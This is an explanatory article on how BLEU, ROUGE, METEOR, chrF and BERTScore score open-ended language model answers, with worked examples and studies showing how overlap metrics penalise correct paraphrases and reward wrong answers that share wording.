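# Why BLEU and ROUGE misjudge open-ended language model answers, and how far BERTScore does better

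## What do BLEU and ROUGE count, and how is a metric itself tested?

Automatic evaluation metrics are programs that score the quality of a text. Researchers use them to compare language models on open-ended answers, meaning free-text answers for which many different wordings or contents can be right. The metric compares the model's answer, called the candidate, with an existing good answer to the same question, called the reference. The reference is usually written by a person.

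BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics from the early 2000s, score a candidate text by counting the word sequences it shares with a reference text. BERTScore, introduced by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), compares words through the numerical representations a language model gives them in context, so two different words can count as a match. All three metrics remain in use. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed summarization papers from recent language-processing conferences and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%.

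Automatic metrics are attractive mostly because they save labor. Lin noted in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual check of the summaries in one large evaluation would take more than 3,000 hours. A program can score them in minutes and gives the same scores each time.

### What the two were built for

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in 2002 to score machine translation. They designed it to score a whole test corpus at once, ideally against several reference translations of each sentence, because two good translators rarely choose the same words. Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 to score summaries. He tested it on data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST.

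Translation and summarization both limit what a writer can say, because a translator has to convey the meaning of the source sentence and a summarizer has to select from one article. Other researchers then applied the metrics to less constrained tasks. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) lists question answering, reading comprehension and image captioning among the uses of ROUGE.

### BLEU: clipped precision and a penalty for short texts

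An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. "Police killed the gunman" contains four 1-grams (the single words), three 2-grams ("police killed", "killed the", "the gunman"), two 3-grams and one 4-gram. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

Plain precision has a loophole. Take the candidate "the the the" and the reference "the dog saw the cat". Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so its precision is 3/3, a perfect score for gibberish. BLEU therefore clips the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, and the clipped precision is 2/3. In general:

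$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{cand}(g),\ \text{ref}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{cand}(g)}$$

Here *g* runs over the different n-grams in the candidate, and cand(*g*) and ref(*g*) are the number of times *g* occurs in the candidate and in the reference. With several references, ref(*g*) is the highest count in any one of them. For a whole corpus, BLEU adds up the numerators and denominators of all the sentences separately, then divides.

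The full score combines the precisions for n = 1 to 4:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)$$

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean, which falls much more than an ordinary average when one term is small. Precisions of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.50 and a geometric mean of 0.44. If the last precision drops to 0, the ordinary average falls only to 0.45, but the geometric mean falls to 0.

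BP is the brevity penalty, *c* the total number of words in the candidates and *r* the total number in the references (if a sentence has several references, the one closest in length to the candidate counts). The penalty is needed because precision depends only on the words the candidate contains, so a candidate could stop after two matching words and have a precision of 1. With the penalty, a candidate 20% shorter than the reference keeps 78% of its score, and one half as long keeps 37%. Long candidates need no separate penalty, since every surplus word already lowers the precision.

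### Why a single sentence needs smoothing

Over thousands of sentences, at least one 4-gram almost always matches. A single short answer may have no matching 4-gram, which makes the product of the n-gram precisions, and therefore BLEU, exactly 0. In an example from Lin's paper, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidate is "police kill the gunman". Three of the four words match, and so does one of the three 2-grams ("the gunman"), but no 3-gram or 4-gram does. BLEU is therefore 0, the same as for a candidate that shares no words with the reference.

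Smoothing replaces the zeros with small values. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven ways to do this. One replaces each zero match count with a fixed small number, 0.1 in the paper's tests. Another, used in NIST's official scoring program, replaces the first zero with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on. A third adds 1 to the matches and to the totals for n = 2 to 4. For "police kill the gunman", these methods give 0.19, 0.35 and 0.50 respectively. The same answer, scored against the same reference, can therefore legitimately get a BLEU score anywhere from 0 without smoothing to 0.50. A BLEU score for a single answer is hard to interpret unless the smoothing method is reported with it.

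### ROUGE: recall, F1 and the longest common subsequence

ROUGE-N turns the fraction around. It measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate reproduces:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{cand}(g),\ \text{ref}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{ref}(g)}$$

ROUGE-N has the same numerator as BLEU, the clipped n-gram count, but its denominator is the number of n-grams in the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. With several references, Lin scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest score.

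Recall has the opposite loophole from precision: a candidate can raise it by running on. Suppose the candidate is "police killed the gunman near the station on Friday". It contains every word of the four-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 4/4. Its precision is 4/9. The usual compromise is F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

This candidate's F1 is 0.62. Recall alone made more sense in the DUC evaluations than it does for a chatbot's answers, because DUC set target lengths of 10, 50, 100, 200 or 400 words, which limited how much a system could write.

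ROUGE-L drops fixed n-grams. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has *m* words and the candidate *n*, then

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}$$

and ROUGE-L combines the two, nowadays usually as F1. Lin's motive was word order. He set "police kill the gunman" beside "the gunman kill police", which has a very different meaning. The table gives the scores of both, and of a third candidate from his paper, against "police killed the gunman". All the texts are four words long, so precision, recall and F1 coincide.

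| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU (add-one smoothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Only ROUGE-L separates the first candidate from the second, in which the gunman does the killing. The first has a three-word subsequence in common with the reference, "police … the gunman", while the second shares only "the gunman" in order. The clumsy third candidate beats the first on every measure except ROUGE-L because it contains the exact form "killed".

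A results table that reports only "ROUGE" therefore doesn't identify the exact score. *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance* (2022) found that papers often report "ROUGE-1" without stating whether the score is recall, precision or F1. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, most papers now report the F1 of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, although this choice has no empirical basis; DUC used recall from 2005 on.

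Grusky measured how much ROUGE scores depend on the settings used. He scored a trivial summarizer, which copies the first three sentences of a news article, under ten configurations. On a scale of 0 to 100, reporting recall instead of F1 raised its ROUGE-1 by 10.88 points, and not splitting the text into sentences lowered its ROUGE-L by 11.17 points. The five best systems on the same data differed by about half a point in ROUGE-1. Of the 2,834 papers with ROUGE scores that he reviewed, 5% listed their settings.

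### How researchers test a metric

Researchers test a metric by measuring how well its scores agree with human ratings of the same candidates. Three correlation coefficients are common, and each runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's *r* measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line. Spearman's *ρ* is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's *τ* is the share of candidate pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

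The choice of what to correlate matters at least as much as the coefficient. Say that *N* systems each answer the same *M* questions, and write $x_{ij}$ for the metric's score of system *i* on question *j* and $z_{ij}$ for the human score. A system-level test first averages over the questions and then correlates *N* pairs of averages:

$$C_{\text{system}} = c\big((\bar{x}_1, \dots, \bar{x}_N),\ (\bar{z}_1, \dots, \bar{z}_N)\big), \qquad \bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_{ij}$$

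where *c* is any of the three coefficients and $\bar{z}_i$ is the matching average of the human scores. A segment-level test keeps the single answers apart. One common form correlates the *N* answers to each question and averages the results:

$$C_{\text{segment}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c\big((x_{1j}, \dots, x_{Nj}),\ (z_{1j}, \dots, z_{Nj})\big)$$

A metric can pass the system-level test and fail the segment-level one. In this invented example, three systems answer three questions. Human raters give every answer from system A a 4, every answer from B a 3 and every answer from C a 2. The table shows the metric's scores.

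| System (human rating) | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B (3) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C (2) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The metric's averages put the systems in the right order and the right distance apart, so the system-level correlation is 1 on all three coefficients. On question 1, however, the metric reverses the raters' order. Over all three questions it orders 4 of the 9 pairs as the raters do, which makes Kendall's *τ* −0.11, slightly worse than the 0 expected from random ordering. Each single score is the system's true quality plus a large error, and the errors cancel in the average. On question 1, for example, A may have worded its answer unlike the reference. Someone could therefore trust this metric to choose between systems, but not to grade a single answer.

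In real data, too, BLEU agrees with human raters much better on whole systems than on single sentences. Chen and Cherry used human judgements of translations into English from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. Single-sentence BLEU had a *τ* of 0.165 with the raters' judgements without smoothing, and 0.236 with the best smoothing method. This means BLEU picked the translation that the rater preferred about 58 times in 100 without smoothing and 62 times with it, where chance gives 50. At the system level, Spearman's *ρ* was 0.887, with or without smoothing. *ρ* and *τ* are not on quite the same scale, but that cannot explain a gap this large.

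Lin originally tested ROUGE at the system level, by correlating systems' average ROUGE scores with their average human scores. For 100-word summaries of single articles, ROUGE-2 reached a Pearson correlation of 0.84 over the 12 systems from 2001 and 0.99 over the 14 from 2002. Correlations were lower for summaries of several articles at once; ROUGE-L with one reference got between 0.49 and 0.62 on the 100-word task. These are good results for comparing summarizers, which was Lin's aim, but they do not show whether ROUGE can grade a particular summary.

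Even at the system level, a metric's high correlation with human judgement can come mostly from telling very good systems from very bad ones. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) kept only pairs of systems whose automatic scores were as close as they usually are in practice. Their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement on those pairs was near 0. The Kendall and Spearman coefficients count a swap between two nearly equal systems as a full error, which is why WMT has used Pearson at the system level since 2014, according to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020).

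These choices affect how metrics rank. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ranked 32 metrics by their agreement with human raters, using 12 combinations of coefficient and grouping. On a standard summarization dataset, no two combinations produced the same ranking. System-level grouping was the weakest at telling two metrics apart, as one would expect, since a test usually has a few dozen systems at most but hundreds of answers from each. A claim that one metric correlates better with human ratings than another is therefore incomplete without the grouping and the coefficient.

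The choice of references is another source of instability. *References Matter* used three datasets with several human summaries per document and ranked the same systems repeatedly, each time drawing a different human summary as the only reference. The BLEU and ROUGE rankings from different draws agreed only very weakly to moderately. Lin found that using more references raised the correlations somewhat, "though not much", on his single-article summaries. For translation, *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found no gain from additional references on WMT data from 2019. *References Matter* also scored each human summary against the other people's summaries of the same document. The human writers averaged between 25 and 29 on ROUGE-L, where an exact copy gets 100.

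## Why do BLEU and ROUGE mark down correct answers in other words?

BLEU and ROUGE credit a word only when the exact same string appears in both the answer and the reference. A correct answer therefore loses points for using a different term, while a wrong answer to the same question can gain points by repeating the reference's phrasing.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference is "the patient had a myocardial infarction" (a heart attack). One model correctly answers "the patient had an MI", using the standard abbreviation. Another incorrectly answers "the patient had a cerebral infarction", which is a stroke. The reference has six words and five 2-grams. The table lists what each answer shares with it.

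| | the patient had an MI (correct) | the patient had a cerebral infarction (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 3 of 5: the, patient, had | 5 of 6: the, patient, had, a, infarction |
| Matching 2-grams | 2 of 4: the patient, patient had | 3 of 5: the patient, patient had, had a |
| Matching 3-grams | 1 of 3: the patient had | 2 of 4: the patient had, patient had a |
| Matching 4-grams | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3: the patient had a |
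| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0 | 0.54 |

F1 simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the total number of n-grams in the two texts. For ROUGE-1 this gives 2·3/(5+6) = 0.55 for the correct answer and 2·5/(6+6) = 0.83 for the wrong one. For ROUGE-2 it gives 2·2/(4+5) = 0.44 and 2·3/(5+5) = 0.60. The wrong answer is as long as the reference, so it pays no brevity penalty, and its BLEU is

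$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot\tfrac{2}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\tfrac{1}{12}\right)^{1/4} = 0.54$$

The correct answer shares no 4-gram with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0. Add-one smoothing raises that score to 0.41 but raises the wrong answer's to 0.64.

The abbreviation "MI" matches nothing in the reference, and it changes "a" to "an", which breaks another match. It also makes the correct answer one word shorter, so BLEU multiplies its score by a brevity penalty of 0.82.

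Most of the remaining credit comes from "the patient had", which almost any answer to the question would contain. Without those words, "MI" scores 0 against "myocardial infarction", while "cerebral infarction" still gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.50.

### Missed equivalents and cheap errors

Correct answers in other words score low because BLEU and ROUGE treat every difference in spelling as a difference in meaning. This affects names and numbers as well as abbreviations. Exact match, which accepts an answer only if the whole string agrees with a reference, has the same problem. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) describes a model that named Apple's chief executive as "Tim Cook" when the reference was "Timothy Donald Cook". Exact match counted that as just as wrong as "Tim Apple". *PoTRE*, a 2026 paper on reasoning methods, reports that exact match also rejected the correct answer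 7/5 when the reference was 1.4.

A ROUGE score can depend on the choice of n. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) includes the pair "8 September 2010" and "September 8, 2010". The two dates contain the same three words, so ROUGE-1 is 1, but they share no 2-gram, so ROUGE-2 is 0.

The wrong answer scores high because ROUGE and BLEU count "cerebral" as one word among six, although the whole diagnosis depends on it. Negation lowers the scores just as little. "The patient had no myocardial infarction" gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.83 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.60, the same as the stroke answer.

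Zhang and colleagues open the BERTScore paper with an example in everyday words. The reference is "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same but shares only one word with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.25. The candidate "people like visiting places abroad" is about travel but shares two words, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.44. BLEU also scores the travel sentence higher.

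### Why longer n-grams and shorter answers make it worse

A text of *L* words contains *L* − *n* + 1 n-grams, and a single word can belong to as many as *n* of them. Replacing one word by a synonym therefore breaks one 1-gram but up to four 4-grams, and there are fewer 4-grams to begin with. Away from the ends of the text, the share that survives is

$$1 - \frac{n}{L - n + 1}$$

The table shows what one synonym near the middle does to an otherwise perfect copy of the reference.

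| Length of the answer | 1-grams kept | 2-grams kept | 3-grams kept | 4-grams kept | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 10 words | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 5 words | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every fourth word of an answer differs from the reference, the two share no 4-gram, however long the answer is, and unsmoothed BLEU is 0 although three quarters of the words match. An answer of three words or fewer contains no 4-gram, so even an exact copy of the reference has a fourth precision of 0/0, and its score depends on how the program handles that case.

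Researchers have run into this in practice. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) compared chat replies with the replies people had given. Only four had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth, and the paper recommends stopping at 2-grams. *Med-U1* (2025) describes trying BLEU as the reward for training a medical model. The answer "6:01" scored 0.01, and the team switched to an average of ROUGE-L and an exact match score.

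### What a light paraphrase does to ROUGE

Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) tested ROUGE in *Sci2Pol*, a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs. They reworded five bullet points from an expert's brief on central banks and climate risk, changing "Central banks vary substantially", for example, to "Substantial variation exists across central banks". They report an F1 of 0.41 for ROUGE-1, 0.16 for ROUGE-2 and 0.23 for ROUGE-L, and conclude that ROUGE scores fall sharply under harmless rewording.

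Those scores are too low for the two texts as printed in the paper. Long stretches are identical in both, including the last fourteen words. A direct count gives about 0.75 for ROUGE-1, 0.53 for ROUGE-2 and 0.62 for ROUGE-L. The test also uses only one pair of texts. It still supports the weaker claim that a paraphrase can keep the message almost intact but lose a quarter of its ROUGE-1 score and nearly half of its ROUGE-2 score.

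### Where the metrics held up in question answering, and where they broke

Whether this matters on average depends on how much freedom a question leaves. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, tested the metrics on three datasets that differ in this respect:

- NarrativeQA asks about the plots of books and films, and people wrote two reference answers to each question.
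- SemEval-2018 Task 11 asks commonsense questions about everyday situations. It was a multiple-choice test, and the researchers turned it into a free-response one by using the correct option as the reference.
- ROPES asks about causes and effects, and the model copies its answer from the text. The question usually names two possible answers, one of them wrong.

On each dataset, one model answered the questions. The researchers removed every answer that matched a reference exactly, since any metric gets those right. Two of them rated 300 to 500 of the remaining answers from 1 to 5 by how well each captured the reference's information. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric's scores and these ratings on individual answers. METEOR is an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms. Token F1, the standard score for short answers, is in effect ROUGE-1 F1 computed after lowercasing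 the text and removing punctuation and articles.

| Metric | NarrativeQA | SemEval as free response | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |
| BLEU-4 | 0.56 | 0.44 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.57 | – |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.64 | – |
| Token F1 | – | – | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The overlap metrics did fairly well on NarrativeQA. All of them did worse on the converted SemEval questions, whose answers are freer in form and often share no words with the passage. BERTScore's performance dropped the most, so comparing embeddings did not solve the problem on the free-response task in this early test.

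ROPES includes a clear example of a serious error that token overlap penalizes too little. A question asked the model to choose between tip A and tip B, and it answered "tip A" when the reference was "tip B". The raters gave this 1 out of 5, but token F1 gave it 0.66. Without the clean-up step, F1 would be 0.50, because one of the two words matches. That step deletes articles and apparently treated the "A" as one, leaving only "tip", which has perfect precision.

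In one NarrativeQA example, the question was who comes to pick up a package. The references were "drug dealers" and "the drug dealer", and the model answered "two men". Both raters scored the answer 5 out of 5, because the two men in the story are the drug dealers. ROUGE-L and METEOR scored it 0. A synonym dictionary would not help, because "two men" and "drug dealers" are equivalent only in this story.

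*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, a 2021 study, separated answer pairs that share words from those that don't. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, ROUGE-L had a Pearson correlation of 0.56 with human judgement for pairs with at least one word in common, and 0.10 for pairs with none. BLEU and token F1 are 0 for every pair with no words in common, so a correct paraphrase in that group gets the same score as nonsense.

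### How often correct answers fail today

Language models answer in their own words, so their correct answers differ in wording from the reference more often than those of older systems, which copied answers from a passage. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), people checked the answers of 12 systems to 301 factual questions. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, exact match marked 12.6% of the answers correct, while human judges marked 71.4% correct. Token F1, which gives partial credit, averaged 27.5. Part of this gap comes from answers in full sentences instead of a word or two, but more than half of all the matching failures were answers with the same meaning as the reference. Token F1 also ranked the systems differently from the judges, with a Kendall's *τ* of 0.37 between the two rankings.

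Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, did a larger audit on questions about images. They gave an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade answers, over 37,000 answers that the official scorers had marked wrong. They then checked 570 of its verdicts by hand, and in that sample people also accepted 97.6% of the answers the judge had accepted. On ST-VQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, 28% to 48% of the answers marked wrong were acceptable, depending on the model. One was "Air France" for the reference "Airfrance". The official scorers use exact match or close variants, which are stricter than ROUGE, but ROUGE-1 would also give this answer 0 because the two strings have no word in common.

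The judge's acceptance rate depends heavily on the kind of answer, since a phrase can be written correctly in many more ways than a number can. The judge accepted 39.2% of the rejected answers that listed several items and 36.4% of those that read out a piece of text. On a chart benchmark where 86% of the answers are numbers, dates or yes/no, it accepted at most 4%.

In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, exact match missed about 47% of the answers that reviewers counted as correct. After the review, Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking rose from fifth place to third. Weaker models' scores generally rose by a larger percentage, so exact match can exaggerate the gaps between models.

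### Stemming and synonym tables

The simplest fix is stemming, which strips endings so that "killed" and "kill" become the same token. ROUGE offers it as an option, and it raises the ROUGE-1 score of "police kill the gunman" against "police killed the gunman" from 0.75 to 1. Stemming doesn't match "bought" with "buy", or "MI" with "myocardial infarction". Each language also needs its own stemming rules. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) includes a correct Russian answer that failed a string test because the names of Brazil and Portugal had different grammatical endings in the sentence.

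METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie published in 2005 for machine translation, goes further. It pairs each word of the candidate with at most one word of the reference, in stages: first identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms from a dictionary. Later versions add a table of paraphrases. With *m* matched words, precision P and recall R, the original score is

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10\,PR}{R + 9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^3\right)$$

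Recall counts nine times as much as precision. *k* is the number of unbroken runs the matched words form, so scrambled word order lowers the score. "Police kill the gunman" gets 0.99, since all four words match in one run.

The original METEOR fails on the heart attack example because it pairs single words, and "MI" stands for two. The correct answer gets 0.50 and the stroke answer 0.81, almost the same reversal as with ROUGE. A paraphrase table could fix this, but only if it contains that pair. Zhang and colleagues report that METEOR also scores the sentence about travel higher than the one about imported cars.

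Still, METEOR's synonym matching helps when its dictionary lists the synonym. METEOR was the best metric on both free-answer datasets in the 2019 study. In the 2021 comparison, its correlation with human judgement on the SQuAD pairs with no word in common was 0.38, against 0.10 for ROUGE-L. But METEOR needs these dictionaries, and Zhang and colleagues count only five languages with its full set of features.

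### Character n-grams

chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words, usually of one to six characters, and combines their precision and recall with more weight on recall. It needs no dictionary. *Skin-SOAP* (2025), a project that generates clinical notes, uses the related chrF++ because it tolerates differences such as "carcinoma" against "carcinomas". As single words these two have no overlap at all, but their chrF is about 0.88.

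In their survey of ways to measure meaning, *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) note that chrF handles spelling and word forms but does not measure equivalence of meaning. For example, against "myocardial infarction", the wrong answer "cerebral infarction" gets a chrF of about 0.57 because they share a long run of letters, while the correct abbreviation "MI" scores close to 0. Related medical terms often share Greek or Latin parts, so similar spelling is a poor guide to whether two diagnoses are the same.

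### More references and lists of aliases

Another approach keeps the metric and adds more correct answers as references. If "the patient had an MI" becomes a second reference, an answer with that wording scores 1. But another model may write "the patient suffered a heart attack", whose best ROUGE-1 against either reference is 0.50. The number of correct wordings grows too fast to collect them all. If four words in a sentence each have two good alternatives, the sentence already has 3⁴ = 81 correct versions.

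Extra references had mixed effects on agreement with human raters in summarization and translation, and the evidence from short answers is similar. TextVQA, one of the benchmarks in the 2026 image audit, has ten reference answers per question, but Ye and colleagues found that 21% to 32% of the rejected answers were acceptable.

For names, a program can collect the alternatives automatically. Si and colleagues looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every alias listed there. For TriviaQA, they used the Wikipedia aliases included in the dataset. The share of answers found in the database and the gain in exact match both varied a lot.

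| Dataset | Answers with aliases | Accepted answers per question, before and after | Exact match, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88% | 1.0 → 14.0 | 49.9 → 54.7 |
| Natural Questions | 72% | 1.7 → 13.0 | 34.9 → 36.4 |
| SQuAD | 32% | 1.0 → 5.6 | 18.9 → 19.6 |

The researchers checked 150 answers whose mark had changed from wrong to correct, 50 from each dataset, and judged 145 of them to be correct. TriviaQA gained most because 93% of its answers are named things such as people and places. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that numbers and common phrases are unlikely to be in such a database.

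An alias can also be wrong for a particular question. When Si and colleagues used aliases to find extra training passages for SQuAD, 16 of 50 sampled additions were wrong. One question asked for the nickname of Everton football club, and the database listed "Everton F.C." as an alias for the correct answer, "the people's club". Medical abbreviations have the same problem, since "MI" can also mean mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve.

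Medicine has unusually good alias lists, but they help more with synonyms than with abbreviations. *CliniQ* (2025) tested searches of patient records, a different task that also depends on matching different terms for the same thing. Adding synonyms from UMLS, a large medical thesaurus, raised a keyword search's score on synonym matches by 8 points. The search methods in the study remained weak on abbreviations.

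Stemming, synonym tables, extra references and alias lists all accept more matches. They can raise the MI answer's score, but none of them removes the credit the stroke answer gets for its five matching words. Some recent benchmarks for short factual answers use string matching only as a first pass. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), which asks models to list all the members of a set, accepts items that match after normalization and sends the rest to an LLM judge. The judge is instructed to accept aliases, abbreviations and translations, and to reject different entities with similar names.

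## What happens when the answer is a rationale or a long explanation?

A rationale is a free-text explanation of why an answer is right. Two good rationales for the same answer can order their steps differently, differ in length, or use different facts. Whole sentences can therefore fail to match, whereas a synonym in a short answer affects only a few words.

Researchers still score rationales by comparing them with a human-written one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, reports BLEU and BERTScore against human-written explanations as a sign of how plausible users will find a model's explanations.

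### One question, four rationales

The table shows scores for four rationales answering the question "Is 126 divisible by 6?" Each is scored against this reference rationale: "The number ends in an even digit, so two divides it. Its digits add up to nine, so three divides it. It is therefore divisible by six." Three of the four are valid. The one with a missing step is invalid because it checks only divisibility by two, and 14, for example, is divisible by two but not by six.

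| Rationale | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reordered:** Its digits add up to nine, so three divides it. The number ends in an even digit, so two divides it. It is therefore divisible by six. | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| **Reworded:** The last digit is 6, a multiple of 2. Summing the digits gives 9, a multiple of 3. So 126 is a multiple of 6. | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
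| **Different argument:** Six times twenty is 120. Adding another six gives 126. It is therefore divisible by six. | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| **Missing step (invalid):** The number ends in an even digit, so two divides it. It is therefore divisible by six. | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

Reordering hardly matters for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or BLEU, but ROUGE-L falls to 0.63 because only one of the two swapped sentences can belong to the longest common subsequence. (A program that splits the text into sentences first gives the reordered version a ROUGE-L of 1, another case where a setting changes the score.)

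The reworded version makes the same argument as the reference but gets the lowest ROUGE-1 score of the four, because the only words they share are "the", "digit", "digits", "so" and "is". The multiplication argument scores slightly higher only because it ends with the same sentence as the reference, and without that sentence it would score 0.11. The invalid rationale scores much higher than both because it copies the reference and leaves out a step.

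### Same content in another form, and different content

The reworded version and the multiplication argument both score low, but for different reasons, and only one of these problems can be fixed within the metric.

The reworded version states the same facts as the reference, so a metric that treated "a multiple of 3" as similar to "three divides it" could give it a higher score. BERTScore partly does this. It matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, regardless of position, so a change of wording or order lowers the score less than it does with ROUGE.

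The multiplication argument rests on facts that the reference doesn't contain, such as "six times twenty is 120", so even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning should give the two arguments a low score. Because the reference lacks these facts, comparing the texts also can't establish that the argument is valid. Checking its validity takes either a second reference with the same argument or a judge who can do the arithmetic.

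Explanations of images raise the same problem. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for models that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers, gives the example "Is the girl happy?" The answer "yes" could be explained by her big smile or by her team having just scored a goal. In another example, the model had to explain why a picture contradicts the statement that people are flying kites at the beach. The reference explanation was "construction site is different from the beach", while the best model wrote that people can't be flying kites while standing on a street. The paper counts this as an accurate description that justifies the answer, but BLEU and ROUGE are 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

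Length causes a third difficulty, even when a rationale includes everything in the reference. If the reference has *m* words and the candidate *n*, with *n* at least as large as *m*, the highest possible ROUGE-1 F1 is

$$F_{1}^{\max} = \frac{2m}{m+n}$$

A candidate twice as long as the reference can have a ROUGE-1 F1 score of at most 0.67, one five times as long at most 0.33, and one ten times as long at most 0.18. These limits apply whether the extra words are padding or a second, equally good argument.

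### How well the scores agree with people on explanations

*e-ViL* also tested the metrics against human ratings, using three datasets that differ in how much room they leave for explanation. VQA-X has questions about ordinary photographs. In e-SNLI-VE, the task is to decide whether an image supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. VCR has questions about scenes from films, and many of them require commonsense guesses about what the characters feel or will do next.

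The researchers ran four models on each dataset and sampled 300 explanations per model and dataset, all for questions that the model had answered correctly. Three annotators judged whether each explanation justified the answer. "Yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no" counted as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With 3,566 rated explanations, this was the largest such comparison at the time. The table gives the Spearman correlation between these ratings and each metric's scores. BLEURT is a learned metric, a model trained on human ratings to predict a quality score.

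| Metric | VCR | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.373 | 0.216 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.050 | 0.131 | 0.399 | 0.238 |
| METEOR | 0.113 | 0.186 | 0.438 | 0.288 |
| BERTScore | 0.138 | 0.189 | 0.431 | 0.293 |
| BLEURT | 0.128 | 0.208 | 0.338 | 0.248 |

BERTScore comes first overall, but it leads METEOR by only 0.005. Its correlation of 0.293 with the raters' ranking is also weak, accounting for about 9% of the variation (0.293 squared). On VCR, BERTScore accounts for about 2%, and the correlations for BLEU and ROUGE-L are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

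The paper suggests that VCR comes out worst because its explanations are more complex or speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. This is plausible, but the benchmark didn't measure how many valid explanations each question has. The references were another source of error, since a candidate could be close to a reference that was itself a bad explanation. When annotators rated the human-written explanations, they answered "no" or "weak no" for 9% of those in VQA-X, 12% in VCR and 17% in e-SNLI-VE.

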